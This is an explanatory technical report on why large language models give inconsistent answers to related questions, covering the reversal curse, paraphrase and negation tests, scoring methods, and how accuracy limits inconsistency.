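# Logical and factual inconsistency in large language models, and whether it shrinks as models improve

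## What counts as inconsistency, and how it relates to accuracy

A large language model is inconsistent when it gives incompatible answers to questions that are related by logic or plain meaning. It may name one network when asked where a television series premiered and a different one when asked where the series originally aired. It may also accept both a statement and its negation. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, but a user who asked only once would have no way of noticing the conflict.

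Consistency means giving compatible answers to such tied questions, whether or not the answers are true. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Not everyone uses the words this way. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found that some researchers made up a definition to suit their own experiment, some used a very broad one, and some gave none. Some of the definitions contradict each other.

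A model that got everything right could not contradict itself, so whether inconsistency fades as models improve depends partly on their accuracy. It also depends on which questions people test.

### How a model arrives at an answer

To train a language model, developers first collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words). They then adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it assigns high probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage used another 100 billion, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a third used 50 or 100 billion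 more to help the model handle long documents.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Ettinger and colleagues used these stages to train two models from the same base model: Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes out intermediate steps first. When a model offers this step-by-step writing as a setting, that setting is called its reasoning mode. The stages and their order vary between developers. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before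 preference optimization and ended with an alignment stage.

None of this guarantees that a model's answers will agree with each other. Nothing in the prediction stage explicitly targets consistency, as Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) noted in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text before it, so a different wording or a different earlier conversation can produce different probabilities. The software then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

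Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one model produced 80 different completions when given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The paper traces the variation to how busy the server was. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. When the researchers fixed that order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

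The 80 distinct completions also show that different text need not mean inconsistency. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are right. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero and 57% when the input wording changed. Those figures also count differences in text, and an unknown share of the outputs may have had the same meaning.

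### The relations that tests use

Paraphrase consistency, the easiest kind to picture, means giving the same answer to different wordings of a question. A model should give the same hour whether it is asked "When does the pharmacy close?" or "Until what time is the pharmacy open?"

Negation consistency requires a model to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the same answer to a statement and its double negation. A model that accepts "whales are mammals" should reject "whales are not mammals" and accept "it is false that whales are not mammals".

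Inverse relations express the same fact in opposite directions. If Anna is Tom's mother, then Tom is Anna's son, so a model that can answer "Who is Tom's mother?" should also be able to answer "Who is Anna's son?" The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

A model agrees across contexts when its statements about the same matter are compatible from one context to another. For example, if it tells a visitor that a museum is closed on Mondays, it should not tell the visitor's friend, in a separate chat, that Monday is a good day to visit. A model contradicts itself when it makes two incompatible assertions, whether within one text or in separate contexts.

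To test agreement between repeated runs, someone might ask ten times, in identical words, whether a certain mushroom is edible and count how often the answer changes. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can exaggerate this kind of inconsistency, because it makes the software pick tokens that the model would otherwise rarely produce.

Other relations come from logic, such as transitivity. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. For any relation, someone has to decide which answers are compatible. Elazar and colleagues, who built a set of paraphrased fill-in-the-blank statements called ParaRel, treated two different cities as contradictory birthplaces for one person, but not a city and the country it lies in. They also excluded relations with several right answers from the consistency score. For example, Greece borders both Albania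 and Bulgaria, so a model that names one and then the other has made no mistake.

### Consistent and wrong

A model that says "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent across paraphrases but useless. It also fails every negation test, because it accepts each statement along with its denial, so a perfect score on one type of consistency doesn't imply a good score on another. Elazar and colleagues' comparison included a similar baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation, regardless of the subject. It scored 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy.

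Probabilities can also be consistent without being informative. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked small models how probable a claim was and, separately, how probable its opposite was. The two probabilities should sum to one. A model that always answered 0.5 would pass this test but give the user no useful information. The models they tested did not pass. Across 2,304 situations from a simulated social network, the paired answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, summed to 1.18 on average, so it tended to rate both a claim and its opposite too highly.

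Some real models behave much like the "yes" machine. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six multiple-choice tests, with five paraphrases of nearly every question. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models the correlation was positive (+0.79). On each of the six tests, four of the weakest models had the same accuracy as one another to two decimals, always between 22% and 27%. With four options per question, this would be expected if all four models picked the same option number every time. Paraphrasing a question would not change the answer of a model that did this.

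### What accuracy guarantees

Accuracy nonetheless sets an upper limit on inconsistency. Suppose a model answers paired yes/no questions, such as whether a statement and its negation are true, and answers each form correctly at rate *a*. The two answers in a pair are compatible if both are right, and also if both are wrong, because two errors flip both answers. They conflict only when exactly one is wrong.

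Errors on one form affect a share 1 − *a* of the pairs, and errors on the other form affect another 1 − *a*. Clashes are most frequent when the two sets of errors never fall on the same pair:

disagreement ≤ (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*) = 2(1 − *a*)

No pairs clash when the errors on both forms fall on exactly the same pairs. At 80% accuracy, a model that faces 100 pairs makes 20 errors on each form, so anywhere from 0 to 40 pairs may clash. At 99%, it makes one error on each form, so no more than 2 pairs can clash. At 50% or below, the formula doesn't limit how many pairs can clash.

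Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, proved the same bound for two separately trained models that answer the same questions, and *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) contains another version of it. The bound also holds when a question has more than two possible answers. Two wrong answers can then differ, but whenever two answers disagree, at least one is still wrong.

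How far a model's disagreement falls below the ceiling depends on how often its errors coincide. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the agreement expected if errors are independent, which is *a*² + (1 − *a*)² when both accuracies equal *a*. At 80% accuracy, that is 68% agreement and 32% disagreement, not far from the maximum. If a model with that accuracy disagrees with itself on only 5% of pairs, it is mostly repeating the same mistakes, which looks more like a fixed misconception than noise. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and consistency can be loose when they trained small image classifiers several times. At about 92% accuracy, two training runs disagreed on about 8% of images, against a ceiling of nearly 17%. When the researchers removed every source of randomness from training, disagreement fell to zero while accuracy stayed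 the same.

The bound guarantees low inconsistency only if accuracy is high on both forms of the question. If a model is right at rate *a* on one form and rate *b* on the other, disagreement is at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) and at least the gap between *a* and *b*. Suppose a model reaches 99% on questions in their usual wording and 60% on the negated versions. Its answers must then disagree on between 39 and 41 of every 100 pairs. Rising accuracy forces inconsistency down only on the forms of question where accuracy has risen, and an ordinary benchmark includes only one form of each question.

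Accuracy also limits inconsistency less tightly when each question has more versions. With ten versions of each question and 99% accuracy on every version, up to 10% of the questions could have at least one wrong answer.

### Ways of keeping score

Suppose a model is asked a question whose correct answer is Paris, first in its original wording and then in three paraphrases. It answers Paris to the original and to two of the paraphrases, and Lyon to the third. The four answers make six pairs, three of which match, so pairwise agreement is 50%. A score that gives credit only when all versions are correct is zero. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose original answer differs from the majority answer over paraphrases. This question doesn't count as a mismatch, because both are Paris.

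The all-versions-correct score is called family consistency when the versions are logical rewrites of a question. Despite its name, it is a strict form of accuracy, and a model gets no credit for being consistently wrong. Pairwise agreement and the mismatch rate don't depend on whether answers are correct, so a consistently wrong model scores well on them. Another score uses only the questions a model first answered correctly and measures how often its majority answer over paraphrases is wrong. This excludes consistent errors, but it also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions.

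These choices can change which model looks better. In tests by Elazar and colleagues, RoBERTa-large, an early language model, did better than its contemporary ALBERT-xxlarge on pairwise agreement, 56.3% to 52.1%, but did worse on getting all versions correct, 22.5% to 23.8%. A low mismatch rate also means little without the model's accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the small open model Llama-3.1 8B had a mismatch rate of 2.6%, against 13.9% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1. But Llama answered only 0.9% of the questions correctly, against 38.3% for GPT-4.1. Llama was stable largely because it kept declining to answer, and on a subset of the test it left about 95% of the questions unanswered. On school mathematics, where both models attempted the problems, the mismatch rate was 10.6% for Llama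 and 3.1% for GPT-4.1.

Consistency across repeated runs has to be measured separately from accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each agent attempts each task several times, and its score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is its success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, even though both are 50% accurate. Error-incoherence, a similar measure limited to errors, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a steady wrong answer.

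### What "scale" can mean

Claims that larger models are more consistent need to specify what "larger" means. Scale can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or training compute, the total quantity of calculation, which grows with both. Two models can match on one of these measures and differ widely on the others. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Qwen 3 32B each have about 32 billion parameters, but Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo on roughly a sixth as many tokens, and therefore with far less compute.

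A clean test of scale varies model size and keeps the training recipe as constant as possible. A family of models that one developer releases in several sizes comes closest to this. Successive commercial products are less suitable because their makers often keep the sizes secret, as Novikova and colleagues point out about GPT-4. A new release also usually has new data and new post-training, and it may not even be larger. Each earlier GPT release was about a hundred times the size of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. On that estimate, greater training compute could not explain any drop in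 self-contradiction from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

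## Training experiments: facts learned in only one direction

When a commercial model can name a film star's mother but can't name the star when given the mother's name, outsiders can only guess why, because they don't know which sentences the model was trained on. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model on invented facts, in sentences they choose, and then asking about those facts in the reverse direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiment that gave the failure its name.

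### Invented celebrities

The researchers had GPT-4 make up names and matching descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They sorted these into three groups of 30. Every training sentence gave the name first in one group and the description first in another. Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are true in either order. With 30 wordings of each fact in each order, there were 3,600 short documents. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 base models, continuing their training on this small set of new text, and tested them with prompts that did not appear in training.

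For facts taught description first, the largest model, GPT-3-175B, gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For facts taught name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time when prompted with the name, and the right name 0.0% of the time when prompted with the description. The 50.0% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder with a description than with a name. For the same reason, the 0.0% is stronger evidence of one-directional learning than the 0.1%, because the model had to produce only a name, and picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3%.

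Model size made no visible difference. GPT-3 with 350 million parameters showed the same pattern under every training setting that Berglund and colleagues tried, and so did Llama-7b, an open model from Meta. Enlarging the data set to 40,000 documents didn't help either.

A model could score zero even if training had made the correct name ten times more likely, as long as another name was still more likely. The researchers therefore also looked at probabilities. They gave the model a description and compared the log probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, training each three times, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In one run of the largest model, the average log probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, both equivalent to a probability of roughly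 1 in 30,000. The random name's average was slightly higher in 11 of the 12 runs.

The effect extends beyond people and their descriptions. In another of the paper's experiments, Llama models learned instructions for answering particular questions. They gave the taught answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question before the answer, and less than 7% of the time when it put the answer first.

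### The same fact in the prompt

Models can use a fact in both directions when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples and then a sentence about an invented celebrity, and asked for the fact in the other direction. Every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 97% in one.

The difference comes from where the information is. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model only has to find the description and copy the name beside it, whichever came first. After fine-tuning, the model has only the parameter changes that training on the sentence produced. It can use them to answer a question about the description with the name only if they link the description to the name.

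In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund's celebrity data and, separately, put the whole training set into the model's prompt. They then checked which of four names the model rated most probable for each description. It was right nearly every time with the data in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always gave higher ratings to names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. This might also explain why random names tended to score higher in the earlier probability test, if some of them came from the group taught with the description first.

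### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tried real facts. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, a film database, and asked GPT-4 for each one's mother and father. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs. When they started from the parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity 33% of the time. That figure is generous, since it counts a question as correct if at least one of ten attempts was right. The researchers allowed ten because they had asked for "a child" of each parent, and a less famous sibling would have been a fair answer. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 28%.)

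The comparison is biased because the reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already produced in the forward direction. Forward accuracy on those pairs was therefore 100%, and any failure would look like a reversal failure. This bias can't account for the whole gap. The 1,000 celebrities have about 2,000 parents between them, so about 427 pairs were excluded. Even if GPT-4 had answered the reverse question correctly for all of those, its overall reverse score would have been only about 47%.

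The celebrities' fame is harder to rule out as an explanation. Much has been written about Tom Cruise, and some of it mentions his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but little text starts with her. A model asked to name her son therefore has only an obscure name as a clue, and it might fail simply because it has learned very little about that name. GPT-4's training may also have discouraged it from revealing information about private individuals. The researchers checked this possibility with Llama base models, which had no such training, and found that these models too were much better at naming the parent than the child. The researchers still call their conclusions tentative because they don't know what was in the training data.

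Also, not all of the test's failures are contradictions. They include "I don't know" replies, which the model was instructed to give when it lacked the answer. If a model can name someone's mother but can't name the child when given the mother's name, it has a gap in its knowledge. It contradicts itself only if it names the wrong child.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 which line of the US national anthem follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", and it answered correctly. When they gave it that next line and asked what comes before it, it wrongly gave the line about rockets and bombs. The anthem is well known, but people almost always write it out from start to finish, so the error is more likely to come from word order than from obscurity, although this is only one example.

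### Why learning one direction leaves the other untouched

A very small model shows how the failure can arise. Suppose a model has only four names to work with (Nora, Omar, Priya and Quinn), and everything it has learned is in a table of scores. Each row stands for the name in the question, and each column for a possible answer. To answer a question about *u*, the model takes row *u* and turns its scores *S* into probabilities:

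P(*v* given *u*) = exp(*S*[*u*, *v*]) / Σ exp(*S*[*u*, *w*]), where the sum runs over all four names *w*

All the scores start at zero, so every answer has a probability of 25%. Now the model trains on "Nora's spouse is Omar". The standard training rule raises the score of the right answer by the step size times (1 − its probability), and lowers each wrong answer's score by the step size times its probability. With a step size of 1, the table changes to this:

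| Name in the question | Nora | Omar | Priya | Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Priya | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quinn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given Nora, the probability of Omar is now 48%, and repetition will raise it towards 100%. Omar's row hasn't changed, because predicting Omar from Nora didn't use it. If someone asks for Omar's spouse, each name still has a probability of 25%.

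Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the ‘Reversal Curse’ via Training Dynamics* that a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture that language models use, behaves much like this table. Their training data stated some pairs in both orders, so that the model could in principle learn that two relations are inverses, and other pairs in one order only. During training, the probability of a taught answer approaches 1, but the probability of the untaught reverse never rises above that of a blind guess, 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The proof assumes that each name is a single token and that the scores start at zero. The researchers then trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. This model also did no better than guessing on the 60 missing reversals, and the corresponding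 weights stayed close to zero.

A training rule that always strengthened both directions would avoid this, but the same paper points out that a model that learned "John is tall" would then also learn to write "tall is John". The analysis also covers chains of facts. A model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences does not learn to go directly from A to C, although it can reach C by writing out the intermediate step B.

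Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached the same result in a different way and found a possible fix. The model's table has four blocks: wife to husband, husband to wife, wife to wife and husband to husband. If the training facts all run from wives to husbands, training fills the first block. By the theorem, the husband-to-wife block ends up giving every wife the same score for any given husband, so it can't identify the right one.

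The proof uses a known tendency of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters. In this model, it tends towards the weights that fit the data with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that favors simple, repetitive patterns. In an example with a single couple, the wife-to-husband score is 1 and the husband-to-wife score is *x*. If there is nothing else to learn, the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* = 0. If the model must also learn that each person is identical to themselves, two more scores are set to 1 and the norm becomes √(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|). This is smallest at *x* = 1, where it equals 2, compared with 2.24 at *x* = 0. The table with the smallest norm therefore includes the reverse fact, although no training sentence stated it. The full proof has more conditions, and it gives the model in advance a "wife" relation that is the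 exact opposite of "husband".

In a real language model, the trick only partly worked. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on 100 couples made by pairing names at random. Trained on the forward facts alone, the model answered none of the reverse questions correctly. Adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" left accuracy at zero, and the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy rose to about 50% when the researchers used sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. Such a sentence adds no logical information, but it trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about somebody's wife, which is most of what the reverse question requires. Accuracy also depended heavily on name length, at nearly 100% for one-token names and 10% for three-token names.

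### Word order and the meaning of inverse relations

Perhaps the models just haven't learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this by training small models from scratch on invented families, so that nothing from the web could interfere. Their design varies the relation and the order of the names separately, though the two usually change together. If the training text says "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but still goes from A to B. "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation and goes from B to A.

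Under good training conditions, the models correctly answered more than 95% of the questions that needed the inverse relation but kept the names in the same order as in training. Accuracy was far lower on questions that reversed the order. It dropped similarly for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn. The gap between the two directions almost disappeared for people's jobs, where the training text contained both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". So the models had learned the logic of the relations and failed because of the order in which the names had appeared. The evidence comes from small models and template sentences. The researchers extended their work to a pretrained model, GPT-2 small, but did not test whether it had the same gap.

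### Names that share parts

The theorems above treat each name as a single unit, but real names usually consist of several tokens and share some of them with other people's names. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that this causes the reversal failure. They trained ordinary transformers on invented facts, most of them in both directions, and tested the models on the missing reversals. When they represented each person with a single learned vector instead of a name, the models learned to reverse facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the correct answer always ranks first. With two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

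They suggest two causes. First, a transformer represents a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, and nothing in training ties the two representations together. Second, people with similar names activate some of the same units, so an update about one person also shifts the representation of the other, in proportion to the overlap.

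Wang and Sun's experiments fit this account. A model that predicted a representation of the next person, instead of the tokens of the name, could learn to reverse facts. It did worse with more layers and with more people sharing each first or last name, and some of the deeper versions scored close to zero when 20 people shared each name. Giving each name its own slot in memory recovered much of the loss. But Wang and Sun had to build the positions of the names into the model, and they present their explanation as a conjecture.

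This need not contradict the proof that a one-layer transformer can't learn to reverse at all, because the two settings differ. In the proof, each score in the table can change independently, as in the Nora and Omar example, whereas changing one person's vector in Wang and Sun's models affects many predictions at once. Those models were also trained on thousands of people for up to three million steps, while the 24-layer model that accompanied the proof was trained on 140 pairs in both orders. The curse is probably not an absolute limit of the architecture, though the only ordinary transformers that avoided it here had a vector for each person in place of a name.

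### Remedies

Most remedies add the missing prediction to the training. Golovneva and colleagues did this most literally, by training on text written backwards as well as forwards. They reversed the order of the text but kept the words within names or short stretches in their original order, so a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth would begin with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and end with "Cruise". On the invented celebrities, Llama-2 7B's accuracy rose from 0% to 99% at giving the name for a description, and from 4% to 70% at giving the description for a name.

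The results of training on reversed text depend heavily on the setup. In a simpler test with artificial names, reversing text word by word gave 96% accuracy for two-word names but only 2% for five-word names, because the model had learned the long names backwards. In another test, with the biographies of 100,000 invented people, models could name a person about 99% of the time when given all six biographical details, but almost never when given only a birth date. The name came last in the reversed biographies, so the models had learned to produce it from the full set of details.

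Golovneva and colleagues also tried the method in pretraining, the stage where a model acquires most of its knowledge. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on two trillion tokens, with either all the text in the usual order or half of it reversed. With ten attempts per question, the ordinary model named a celebrity when given a parent 3.9% of the time, and the best reverse-trained model did so 10.4% of the time. The version that reversed random stretches of text scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on standard benchmarks, averaging 48.8% compared with 49.4%, after seeing half as much distinct text.

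Lampinen and colleagues used a language model's ability to reason about text in its prompt to improve its fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence and to draw inferences across documents, then added the results to the training data, so that the data included the facts in both directions. On the invented celebrities, the fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model that had all the training data in its prompt.

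Other methods hide part of a sentence and train the model to restore it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested two versions in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. BERT-Large, an older kind of model, fills a gap using the words on both sides of it. Gemma 3 4B writes from left to right, so the researchers gave it a sentence with a gap and trained it to write the complete sentence afterward. On the invented celebrities, reverse accuracy was 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for Gemma, compared with nearly zero for ordinary left-to-right training. The two models also differ in size and design, so these results don't show which version is better.

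The researchers then hid other words as before, but never the source, which is the entity that comes first in the training sentence and that the reverse question asks for. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets where they tried this, including one on which both methods had scored at least 99.5%. Access to the words on both sides was therefore not enough, and the model also had to be trained to produce the source.

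Diffusion language models extend gap-filling by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several rounds, in any order. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. The diffusion models got 34% to 56% of reverse queries right, depending on sequence length, while left-to-right models got none right. Both types scored at least 96% in the trained direction.

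Practice at filling gaps doesn't fully explain this result. Filling the gap in "___ is B" teaches a model to recover A when B is on the right, but in "B is ___" B is on the left, an arrangement absent from its training. Jeon and colleagues show that, in their one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is a product, α × *Y*. The factor *Y* measures how strongly B suggests A and is the same wherever B appears. The factor α is the attention weight from the gap to B, which depends on position. Training on one arrangement raises *Y*, which can also raise A's score in the other arrangement.

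As the theory predicts, reverse accuracy depended on how the model encoded position. With sequences of ten tokens, it was 11.5% when position altered the stored information. It was 43.1% with the encoding most common in current models, which changes only the attention, and 99.8% with an encoding that treats left and right almost alike. In LLaDA, a full-sized diffusion model, training on one direction also raised the probability of the correct reverse answer, but that probability stayed below the forward one.

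### Two entries for one fact

A model that passes the reverse test after such training might have learned a single fact that it can use in either direction, or it might have stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity of repaired models on a fact and on its reverse. If the two shared one representation, their activity should be more alike than that of unrelated facts, but it was not, and the reverse remained far from the original. The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could learn to recognize a consistent step from any fact to its reverse. For Gemma, the classifier did no better than chance at telling such steps from steps to an unrelated fact. For BERT-Large, it mainly confused them with steps to other facts about the same source.

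This suggests two separate entries. The evidence is limited, since the distances are averages over 20 facts and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it might have missed a more complicated link between the entries. Still, it agrees with the rest of the work on remedies. In the table of scores, recovering A from B and recovering B from A are different cells, and masking fills both because it hides A in some examples and B in others. In Jeon and colleagues' model, one cell serves two word orders, but it still covers only the prediction of A from B, so their result doesn't change this.

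Separate entries can make a model inconsistent because one can change without the other. Suppose a company replaces its director, and someone fine-tunes a model on the sentence "The director of the company is Ms. Silva". If nothing links the two entries, the model may still describe the previous director as the person in charge. The two-entry account predicts this result, but none of these experiments tested such an update.

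### From invented facts to web text

Training experiments can establish causes that questioning a finished model can't. The models in these studies had learned the fact, because they answered the forward question, and they could reverse it when it was in the prompt. They lacked only training in the other direction. Increasing model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters did not fix the failure, at least when the models learned new facts by fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch failed in the same way, but they were much smaller.

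How often the failure affects a model trained on much of the web depends on how the text presents each fact. Popular facts appear many times and in both orders, but many others appear rarely, or only once and therefore in one order. Golovneva and colleagues use this to explain why the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens, and why it occurs with the parents of celebrities. Nobody in these studies counted how many facts the web states in only one order.

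Related facts can also help a model reverse a fact. When Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, with properties and relations like those of real animals and objects, it reversed some of the facts at better than chance. They suggest that it could infer these reversals from other statements. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" but never "eagles are birds" may also have read that eagles have wings, which suggests that they are birds. Real knowledge is full of such connections, and tests that use isolated invented facts are designed without them, so these tests probably exaggerate how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

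More training data can thus make reversal failures rarer without giving a model any general ability to reverse what it learns. Each additional fact that the text states in both orders removes one possible failure, and the remaining failures involve rare facts that few people ask about. Researchers have since put reverse questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but testing a finished product measures the combined effect of its training text, its stored knowledge and any reasoning it does before answering. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model reversed the fact or was trained on it in both orders.

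## Paired questions: negation and logically equivalent rewriting

Whether a model can name a film star's parent or child depends on its training data. A logic question can avoid this dependence by including all the facts needed to answer it. If a model answers one wording of such a question correctly and an equivalent wording incorrectly, missing facts can't be the reason.

### How a rewriting test works

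*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called CRTBench. It has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewrites with known answers. The model has to reply "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". In the family below, every version also states that it is raining.

| Version | Rule | Question | Right answer |
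|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, then the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground isn't wet, then it isn't raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

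The contrapositive of "if P, then Q" is "if not Q, then not P", which is true in exactly the same circumstances. The passive version is a control that changes the grammar but not the logic, so it shows how much trouble unfamiliar wording causes by itself.

There are 50 families for each of seven kinds of logic. One kind tests fallacies, such as concluding that an animal must be a dog because it is a mammal. Another, nested negation, puts up to three negations in front of a simple fact, such as "cats are mammals". Some families replace one of the usual rewrites with another kind, such as a quantifier rewrite, which rephrases a statement about "all" or "some".

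Gu and Chen ran the test in April 2026. "High" in the table below refers to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The other GPT-5.4 rows have reasoning turned off, and o4-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Passive | Negation | Double negation | Quantifier rewrite | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
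| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (high) | 96.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 70.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 83.1 | 95.9 |
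| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 |

The paper describes the rates for each rewrite as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the rewrite right. That can't be correct, because some of the rates are higher than the model's base accuracy on the same families. The rates more likely show how often the two answers were compatible.

### Why 99% accuracy became 60% consistency

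Family consistency requires five correct answers, so even a small error rate on each question can lower it substantially. GPT-5.4-mini got all five right in 60.3% of the families. If it had been as accurate on the rewrites as on the base questions (98.9%), and its errors had been independent, it would have done so in about 95% (0.989⁵).

The difference comes from lower accuracy on the rewrites. The rates in the table imply that about 163 of the model's answers to the 1,400 rewritten questions clashed with its answer to the base question. About 80 of these involved contrapositives and about 54 involved double negations. Accuracy on the rewrites was therefore about 88%. If errors were independent, family consistency would be 0.989 × 0.884⁴, or 60.4%, which is almost exactly the observed figure.

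Most of the failures are also real contradictions. GPT-5.4-mini failed 139 families but got only about four base questions wrong, so in at least 135 families it answered the base question correctly and gave an incompatible answer to a rewrite.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 models on 493 sets of logically related questions, with 1,904 questions in total. The most consistent model, GPT-4.1, had 83.0% accuracy on single questions but only 46.7% consistency on sets. By the same arithmetic, with just under four questions per set, independent errors at that accuracy would leave about 49% of sets free of mistakes. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, ordinary inaccuracy explains nearly all of the gap. In CRTBench, by contrast, base accuracy did not reveal the problem.

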